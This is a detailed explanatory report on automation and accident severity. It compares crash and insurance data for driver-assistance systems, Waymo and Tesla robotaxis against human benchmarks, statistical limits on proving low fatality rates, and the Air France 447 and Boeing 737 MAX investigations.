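In May 2026 a study by General Motors and UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transport research institute, reported that GM cars with emergency braking had 57 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, similar to the PARTS result. They also had 35 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, a reduction four times the PARTS estimate. The GM cars were from model years 2020–2024, while the PARTS data go back to 2015 and average over nine manufacturers with different systems. Better technology could explain the larger reduction, but PARTS found no statistically significant improvement in pedestrian braking between older and newer cars.

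The effectiveness of emergency braking against rear-end crashes did rise, from about 46 per cent in model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent in 2021–2023, but it remained lower on curves, in bad weather and in the dark. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) puts effectiveness at 52 per cent for drivers under 25 but only 35 per cent for those aged 75 and over. Cars with emergency braking also made up a larger share than expected of rear-end crashes on ice and snow, perhaps because the tyres had little grip or the sensors worked less well. About 98 per cent of the rear-end crashes happened on dry or wet roads, so this matters less than it may seem. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes with teenagers, but there was no control group for pedestrian age, so that finding is only tentative.

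### Are the remaining crashes worse?

The injury figures can be used to test directly whether automation makes crashes worse. Among cars without emergency braking in the PARTS data, about 81 in every 1,000 rear-end crashes caused a moderate or worse injury, and ten caused a fatal or serious one. Applying the estimated reductions from emergency braking to those 1,000 crashes leaves 509, of which 36 cause a moderate or worse injury and about 5.8 a fatal or serious one. The share with a moderate or worse injury falls from 8.1 to 7.1 per cent, while the share with a fatal or serious one rises from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent.

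So the remaining rear-end crashes injure people less often but are slightly more likely to be fatal or serious. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which emergency braking is not meant to handle. The increase in severity appears only after PARTS adjusts for drivers, roads and the age of the car, so it is uncertain. In the unadjusted counts, 0.92 per cent of rear-end crashes by equipped cars were fatal or serious, a lower share than for unequipped cars. PARTS could not produce a stable estimate for deaths alone.

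The mix of crashes has a larger effect on average severity. Rear-end crashes are mostly mild, and emergency braking prevents half of them. Crashes with pedestrians are much more dangerous, and the features prevent a much smaller share of those. In the PARTS data, cars without the relevant feature had about 608,000 crashes of the three kinds in the table, and 2.6 per cent of them were fatal or serious. Applying the reductions for emergency braking, pedestrian braking and the fuller lane system would leave about 372,000 crashes, 3.4 per cent of them fatal or serious. Average severity would rise by nearly a third, while the number of fatal and serious crashes would fall by about a fifth. This is only a rough illustration, because the three comparison groups are not the same cars.

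With driver assistance, the crashes that still happen are therefore more severe on average, but only because the technology is best at preventing mild ones. Emergency braking did not increase harm overall, since rear-end crashes became less frequent at every level of injury.

### Fewer claims, larger bills

Insurers study the same question in terms of money. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) estimates claim frequency and the average payment per claim separately, then combines them into overall losses, the same calculation as expected loss. Mazda's most basic package, emergency braking with a collision warning, cut claims for damage to other people's property by 13 per cent, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The fullest package cut them by 39 per cent. Claims for injuries to others fell by 21 per cent with the fullest package, but that fall was not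 statistically significant.

The average claim became more expensive. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles* (2026) attributes this to the cost of replacing sensors and to the loss of cheap, low-speed claims from the average. Actuaries call the second effect "mean shifting", according to Actuarial Review. Mazda's rear emergency braking, for example, works only at about walking pace and prevents many of the car-park bumps that make up most insurance claims.

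Neither cause means that people are harmed more. An identical crash costs more to repair if the bumper contains a radar. HLDI also divided Mazda claims by size and found that the more advanced packages generally brought larger reductions in claims of all sizes, so the higher average does not come from an increase in large claims.

Matt Moore, HLDI's chief insurance officer, argued in August 2026 that crash avoidance systems save money overall even though they raise the average repair bill (Moore, 2026, *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs*). According to Internet Info Agency's *IIHS Study* (2026), cars with emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind-spot monitoring had about 10 per cent fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the driver's own car, but each claim cost about 10 per cent more. These effects almost cancel (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99),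 so most of the saving must come from damage to other people's property, where claims fell by nearly 40 per cent.

### Partial automation

Partial automation (SAE Level 2) keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. Researchers have found little sign that this continuous control prevents more crashes than a brief intervention does.

In an early bulletin, HLDI credited Nissan's ProPILOT Assist system with preventing crashes. HLDI later found that emergency braking cut property damage claims for the Nissan Rogue by 8 per cent, and that neither adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, nor ProPILOT reduced them further. Insurance records do not show what kind of crash led to a claim or where it happened, so claims from minor car-park collisions could have hidden a benefit confined to fast roads.

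In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports from 17 states to compare rear-end and lane-departure crashes on freeways, where a benefit should appear. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes per mile there than Rogues with emergency braking alone. The difference was even larger, at 43 per cent, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers rarely use the system. Lane-departure crashes followed the same pattern, with 25 per cent fewer on freeways and 31 per cent fewer on the slower roads.

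A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. Better headlights may be one reason, because cars with ProPILOT generally had them and the reduction in freeway lane departures was largest in the dark.

The check weakens the case for ProPILOT but doesn't disprove it. Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If owners of the system drove a larger share of their miles on freeways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove there less, and the analysis would have understated any benefit on freeways.

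BMWs with partial automation had 11 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than BMWs with lane keeping alone. The difference is not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from 32 per cent fewer crashes to 17 per cent more. IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, gave a similarly inconclusive result. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs that had it with Cadillacs that had the same other safety features, and found no evidence of a difference. The study identified eight relevant crashes of Super Cruise cars on compatible highways, and the system had been on shortly before only one of them. Owners used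 it for about 18 per cent of their miles on such roads. If it had no effect, there would still be a 20 per cent chance of finding it off in all eight crashes, so even a record of no crashes with the system on would not have been statistically significant.

The newer PARTS data provide a large but indirect test of lane centring, which steers continuously. Cars with lane centring had 4.4 per cent fewer road-departure crashes than cars with no lane feature, and cars with lane keeping but no centring had 5.3 per cent fewer. Lane centring therefore had no detectable benefit beyond that of lane keeping, though PARTS could not determine how often drivers used it or whether it was part of a Level 2 system.

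### Why the results differ

The roads on which drivers use partial automation limit how many crashes it can prevent. By Cicchino's figures, interstate highways carried 26 per cent of US miles in 2021 but had only 10 per cent of crashes. Rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up 6 per cent of all police-reported crashes. If drivers used a system for half of their interstate miles, and it prevented every crash of these two types while in use, it could therefore prevent at most about 3 per cent of all crashes. Using a system mostly on safer roads can also make it look more effective than it is. When one researcher adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving, the gap in crash rates between driving with and without Autopilot shrank.

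The effect on all crashes must be small because freeways are already safe, but Cicchino found no convincing effect on freeway crashes either. Low use may be the reason. She cites *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, which found that 28 per cent of cars with Super Cruise had never used it. Suppose BMW drivers used their system for 18 per cent of freeway miles, as the Cadillac owners did, and it halved the crash risk while it was on. Freeway crashes would then fall by only 9 per cent. If it nearly doubled the risk instead, they would rise by about 17 per cent. Both results fit within the BMW estimate's margin of error, so Cicchino's study could have missed a large benefit or a large harm from using the system. Low use is not a problem with emergency braking, which normally works on every trip without the driver switching it on.

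Partial automation may also add little because emergency braking already prevents the easiest crashes, and this explanation fits the data best. On freeways, emergency braking alone was associated with about half as many rear-end crashes for the Nissan Rogue, and adding adaptive cruise control made no significant further difference. HLDI had found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control had about twice the reduction in property damage claims of those with emergency braking alone. But Cicchino found that these BMWs also had a better version of emergency braking, with a camera as well as radar, so the cruise control may not have caused any of the extra reduction. Partial automation also uses similar sensors to emergency braking and may fail in the same situations.

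Partial automation could have a real safety benefit that is canceled out by drivers paying less attention. Cicchino cites studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer than when driving manually, and did other tasks more often. This is consistent with the behavior of the test-track drivers who waited for their car to avoid an obstacle. However, LeBlanc and colleagues found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. The crash data can't show whether distraction is offsetting a benefit, because a system that prevents ten crashes and causes ten others would have the same crash total as one with no effect.

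There is even less evidence on whether crashes under partial automation are worse. Cicchino did not break down the Nissan and BMW crashes by injury, and there were too few for a breakdown to show much. Rogues with ProPILOT had 69 lane-departure crashes on freeways. In the PARTS data, about one in 19 road-departure crashes of cars without lane assistance was fatal or serious. At that rate, only three or four of the 69 would have been fatal or serious.

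## Robotaxi crash rates against human drivers

A robotaxi drives the whole trip, unlike a car with partial automation, so every mile counts as automated. For comparison, it is difficult to find a human crash rate that covers the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road.

Waymo is the only US robotaxi operator whose crash rate outsiders can calculate with any confidence. Companies must report their crashes to the government but not their mileage, which only Waymo discloses voluntarily, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026).

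### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo publishes its results and the data behind them on a website that it updates every few months. The calculation has five steps:

1. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that operators have had to file with NHTSA since 2021. It counts a crash whoever was at fault, but only if there was contact with the Waymo and the car was not parked, because police records don't count untouched or parked cars as crashed vehicles either.
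2. It takes human crashes from state police records and divides them by official estimates of miles driven. It uses only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven little. Including them would have made the human rate too low for a comparison of city driving.
3. It weights the human rate by where Waymo's cars drive. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, and a taxi service spends more time in them than the average driver does.
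4. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them never reach the police. Every 68 reported crashes therefore count as 100.
5. It multiplies the human rate by Waymo's mileage, which gives the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a human driver and a robotaxi adds one to each total. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 70 per cent higher than it is.

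### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo announced the results in September, and they were still its latest in late November. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
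|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 | 1,023 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Waymo's cars were therefore in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious ones than human drivers would have been. The previous release, from June (Waymo, 2026), covered about 220 million miles and also implied three serious crashes, so the cars seem to have had none in the latest 50 million miles, compared with about eight for human drivers. But the data for the newest quarter are the least complete, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it has a police report to confirm whether an injury was serious.

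The gain varies by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's record is weakest on front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes, against a sixth of the human ones. In most of them the other driver probably ran into the Waymo, which the software can do little about. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which the other vehicle ran into the Waymo and two in which the Waymo ran into the other vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar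 pattern across all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

If robotaxis often provoked crashes by braking abruptly, other drivers would run into them more often than into each other. Teoh and colleagues estimated that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than into human-driven cars, although the margin of error just includes no difference.

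### Are the remaining crashes worse?

Three of Waymo's 182 injury crashes (1.6 per cent) were serious or fatal, compared with about 58 of 1,023 (5.7 per cent) in the human benchmark. If Waymo's injury crashes had been as likely to be serious or fatal as the human ones, about ten would have been, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be below 1 per cent. On these figures, Waymo's crashes are both rarer and milder than human drivers' crashes, which contradicts the claim that automation makes accidents worse.

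The correction for unreported crashes works against Waymo in this test, because it adds about 330 crashes to the human total but no serious ones. Waymo corrects only the any-injury rate. Without the correction, 58 of about 696 human injury crashes, or 8.3 per cent, would have been serious. About four in five human injury crashes would have to go unreported to bring the human share down to Waymo's, but the correction assumes one in three. Waymo's method does not correct the number of airbag crashes, and the comparison using that number also favours Waymo. Waymo had three serious crashes for 80 with an airbag deployment (4 per cent), and the benchmark has 58 for 437 (13 per cent).

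Robotaxis often drive empty, which complicates comparisons of injury rates because fewer people are there to be injured. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Of these, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes in which the Waymo had passengers. In Jang's comparison of all operators, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent of human ones. The figure for occupied robotaxis was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

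Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good defence of the frequency result, but it doesn't settle severity. If half of Waymo's 80 airbag crashes involved an empty car, and an empty car halves the chance that anybody is seriously injured, we would expect about eight serious crashes at the human share instead of 11. The chance of three or fewer would still be only about 4 per cent, but the evidence for lower severity is weaker than it first looks.

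Two other features of the data could make Waymo's crashes look milder. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS studied happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 per cent of the crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's weighting by location should remove some of that difference, but it does not match roads by speed limit. Waymo requests a police report only if its own report to NHTSA rated the injury serious or fatal, so an injury that Waymo rated moderate and the police rated incapacitating would not count. Three such cases would double Waymo's share to 3.3 per cent, still below the benchmark.

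Much of the fall in severity comes from Waymo's cars mainly preventing severe crashes, whereas emergency braking mainly prevents mild ones. Waymo's cars have avoided most crashes at intersections, with pedestrians and with fixed objects, and in many of their remaining crashes another driver hits them from behind.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's own researchers, including Trent Victor, who had run the Volvo test-track experiments, developed the method. They have published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, where peer reviewers checked the reasoning, but the research is not independent of Waymo. Their most recent study there, covering 56.7 million miles, sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections.

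The IIHS study is mostly independent, although it relies on Waymo's mileage figures. To avoid correcting for unreported crashes, Teoh and colleagues judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each robotaxi crash to the police. They started with 977 incident reports from all operators and kept the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the automation driving. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent of these. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower for all such crashes and 81 per cent lower for those with injuries.

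Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and about the same in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo argues in its notes on the data that California's police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. The injury figures for San Francisco, which were 76 per cent lower for Waymo, support this.

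San Francisco also shows how much the human benchmark can vary. The table compares Waymo's and IIHS's estimates of human injury crashes per million miles. IIHS used uncorrected police reports and did not weight its estimates by where Waymo drives.

| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | The same without the reporting correction | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
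| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the reporting correction, Waymo's and IIHS's benchmarks for human drivers are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high in San Francisco. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars concentrate on the city's dense streets, where people crash more. If so, Waymo's benchmark is closer to the truth, but the gap is large enough that Waymo's 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco deserves less trust than its 71 per cent reduction in Phoenix.

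At the IIHS rates, human drivers covering Waymo's mileage in all four cities would have had about 373 injury crashes. Waymo had about 176, or 53 per cent fewer. The comparison is deliberately tilted against Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only police-reported injuries in human drivers' crashes. The net-harm claim therefore fails for injury crashes.

Insurance claims allow a comparison that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars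 explain little of the gap. But liability claims fall mostly on the party at fault, so they tend to leave out crashes in which someone else ran into the Waymo, and they measure the harm the software causes better than all the harm it is involved in.

Hawkins reported in March 2026 that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo answers that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that anyone can download the cases and check them. But outside researchers have to rely on the companies' descriptions of the crashes. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from those descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. IIHS used human readers, but they read the same kind of description, so they may also have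 missed cases in which the robotaxi struck the other vehicle.

Teoh and colleagues make the broader criticism that crashing less often than people doesn't make a car safe. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful but says nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average driver is the right standard for the net-harm claim, because robotaxis replace the driving that people actually do.

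The benefit could also shrink if robotaxis put more traffic on the road. Waymo understates its case when it says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent to cancel its gain. A robotaxi has about 18 per cent of the human injury-crash rate per mile, so it adds to the number of crashes only if fewer than about one in five of its miles replace a mile that a person would have driven. Empty trips replace no human driving, but the crash reports suggest they are far too rare to reverse the result.

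### Other operators

Waymo's record doesn't apply to its competitors. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise, then owned by General Motors, crashed significantly more often, though the data covered well under a million driverless miles by Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

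Jang's method compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, so it needs no mileage data. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes are counted. The driverless data cover all operators, though Waymo had about four-fifths of the crashes. The method can't show whether an operator crashes too often, because a fleet could have ten times the human crash rate with the same mix of crash types.

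Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat. By mid-January 2026 its cars had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Over the same distance, human drivers would have about four minor collisions at Tesla's own figure of one every 229,000 miles, or 1.6 crashes at a NHTSA estimate of one every 500,000 miles. Press reports therefore put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at four to eight times the human rate.

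The eightfold figure is too high because it uses a human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which is roughly what the national count of crashes gives. The right unit for a fleet is crashed vehicles, and by that count human drivers would have had about 2.6 over the same distance. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) adds that the NHTSA estimate covers only police-reported crashes, while Tesla must report much smaller ones. IIHS found that 22 per cent of other operators' crashes were worth reporting to the police. The same share of Tesla's 14 crashes would be about three, close to the human number. Tesla's share is probably higher, because in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. Tesla's early record is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from roughly the human rate to several times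 it.

Tesla started removing the monitors in January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim the company made to investors that July. By then its driverless cars had been in several reported crashes, so the claim depends on what counts as notable. Even a spotless record over that distance would have meant little, because at Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, people would average about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have none about a quarter of the time.

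*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla, counts 24 driverless Tesla crashes in nearly two million miles up to September, 15 of them in August and September. That is about 12 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 public-road crashes of any size in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, or about seven per million, under a reporting rule that captured more trivial contact. Tesla's rate looks worse, but nobody has cleaned its reports the way IIHS cleaned Waymo's, and 24 crashes is a small sample. Only one of them seems to have put anyone in hospital, which is too few to test either the frequency or the severity of injuries.

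A remote employee was driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, a total that includes cars with and without monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. People therefore still take over these cars, but remotely. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi operator. Tesla's newer Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), but that count means little without the mileage.

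### Why deaths are harder to judge

Comparing death rates takes many more miles than comparing injury rates, because deaths are much rarer. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that mild crashes, unlike severe ones, are frequent enough to compare after a few million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but does not compare them separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

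The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how many miles are enough to show that an event is rare. If an event happens at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So if an event has never happened in n miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

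Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, but that doesn't complete the test, because the national rate includes freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, 4,895 vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion human-driven miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six in its 271 million miles. It had at most three, since any fatal crashes are among its three serious ones. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. If none of the three was fatal, the evidence would be much stronger, though the human figure still includes faster roads than most of those Waymo uses.

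Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent the deaths that people now cause, but the simulations cannot reveal deaths that only the software would cause, because the sample contains only crashes involving human drivers.

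A fleet-wide fault that killed 50 people each time it occurred might not have appeared yet in Waymo's 271 million miles. If it has never occurred over that distance, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 1.1 occurrences per 100 million miles. At that rate it would cause 55 deaths per 100 million miles, about 45 times the 2024 national death rate, which NHTSA estimates at about 1.2. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars have such a fault, and 1.1 is an upper limit rather than a likely rate.

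Such a fault would have to occur less than once in about 4.2 billion miles to cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do. Showing that from mileage alone would take about 12.5 billion miles without an occurrence, or 60 years at the four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in June 2026. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but it would also put more cars at risk from the same fault.

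Even those miles would be weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the rule of three assumes a constant risk per mile, and a software update could introduce a defect that none of the earlier miles tested. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, as researchers do with emergency braking, because splitting them would leave too few for each version. Pooling is reasonable for estimating past injury rates, but it can't show whether the next version has a new fault. For that, Waymo has to rely on simulations and reviews before each release.

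## Airline accident investigations: the failures automation introduced

Millions of uneventful miles cannot rule out a fault that has not yet appeared. Once a fault has contributed to an accident, official investigators can trace the chain of causes by recovering the flight recorders, reconstructing what the crew saw and did, and repeating parts of the flight in a simulator. A single investigation can therefore confirm that automation introduced a new kind of failure, as the Überlingen inquiry did for TCAS. It cannot show how many accidents the same equipment had prevented, because investigators do not examine flights that land normally.

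### Air France 447: a failed takeover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight control computers stopped protecting against a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

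| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot flying takes over and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left airspeed display is correct again. The aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
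| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops |
| 2:12 | The pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The ice made the airspeed displays wrong for about a minute at most, but other automation then misled the crew. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the computers discard readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The stall warning therefore went silent while the aircraft was deep in a stall, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The flight director, a pair of bars that show pilots how to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. For about ten seconds the bars indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. BEA suspects that they may have convinced the crew that their actions were correct.

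Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The BEA simulated about the first 54 seconds and found that if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left with little change in pitch or altitude.

A similar accident could have happened without the automation. In December 1974, ice blocked the probes of a Boeing 727 over New York State, and its crew pulled up into a stall and died. On Air France 447 in 2009, the automation contributed by handing over control without notice to pilots with little practice, then giving them misleading signals. The accident therefore only partly supports the claim that automation introduces new failures, because automation led in a new way to a kind of accident that already happened without it.

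To assess whether another crew would have reacted differently, BEA also looked for similar cases and found 13 flights by Airbus A330s and A340s with enough data to study. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and all 13 crews kept control and later re-engaged it. Apart from five deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude. But BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews had not recognised the problem. Nine flights had stall warnings.

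The same failure led to a crash in one of the 14 cases studied. The 13 recoveries alone are too few to rule out a crash rate as high as about 20 per cent. The failure killed an average of 16 people across these 14 cases, although nobody died in 13 of them. The true average is lower, because BEA knew of further cases that it could not study.

Regulators rate failures by the harm they expect, and they had rated the loss of airspeed data "major", two steps below "catastrophic". They assumed pilots would steady the aircraft, diagnose the problem quickly and follow the procedure. Pilots had repeatedly failed to follow it on flights that ended safely, but nobody had connected those cases. Years of data on close calls also went unexamined before the Washington collision. After the Air France crash, test pilots for the European regulator, EASA, tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed the "major"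 rating.

The most direct remedy, replacing the probes, was already under way. Air France had fitted a newer model to the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash, and it finished replacing the old ones on 11 June. EASA then banned the old model from these aircraft. In 2010 it also told crews to wait until the speeds had been plausible for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot, which might otherwise follow false readings. Air France added simulator training on unreliable airspeed and high-altitude flying. BEA also wanted changes to the automation, including a review of why the stall warning stops at low measured speeds.

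### The Boeing 737 MAX: software that trusted one sensor

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles. The original version worked like this:

1. A vane on the outside of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.
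3. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset itself. It then pushed the nose down again if the reading was still too high.

The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), its account of returning the aircraft to service, lists the single sensor and the repeated commands after a reset as the first two safety issues.

The first crash began with a replacement vane on a Lion Air MAX, which Indonesian investigators found had the wrong calibration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The aircraft had trouble on its next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, but the crew carried on and landed safely. Their defect report was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault, according to the accident summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*. On the morning of 29 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while a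 different crew tried to pull it up, which Gates, Miletich and colleagues of the Seattle Times called a tug of war. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, from Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers the maintenance and the earlier crew's decision to fly on as well as the design of MCAS. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* summarises its nine contributing factors. The designers had assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction in a certain way, which followed industry guidelines but was wrong. Because of this assumption, they judged a single sensor acceptable, and the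 design met every certification requirement. The designers of the MAX and the regulators who had assessed the A330 therefore made the same mistake of counting on the crew as a backup without good evidence that crews would behave as expected.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. MCAS had again acted on false sensor readings. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing is an American company, found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

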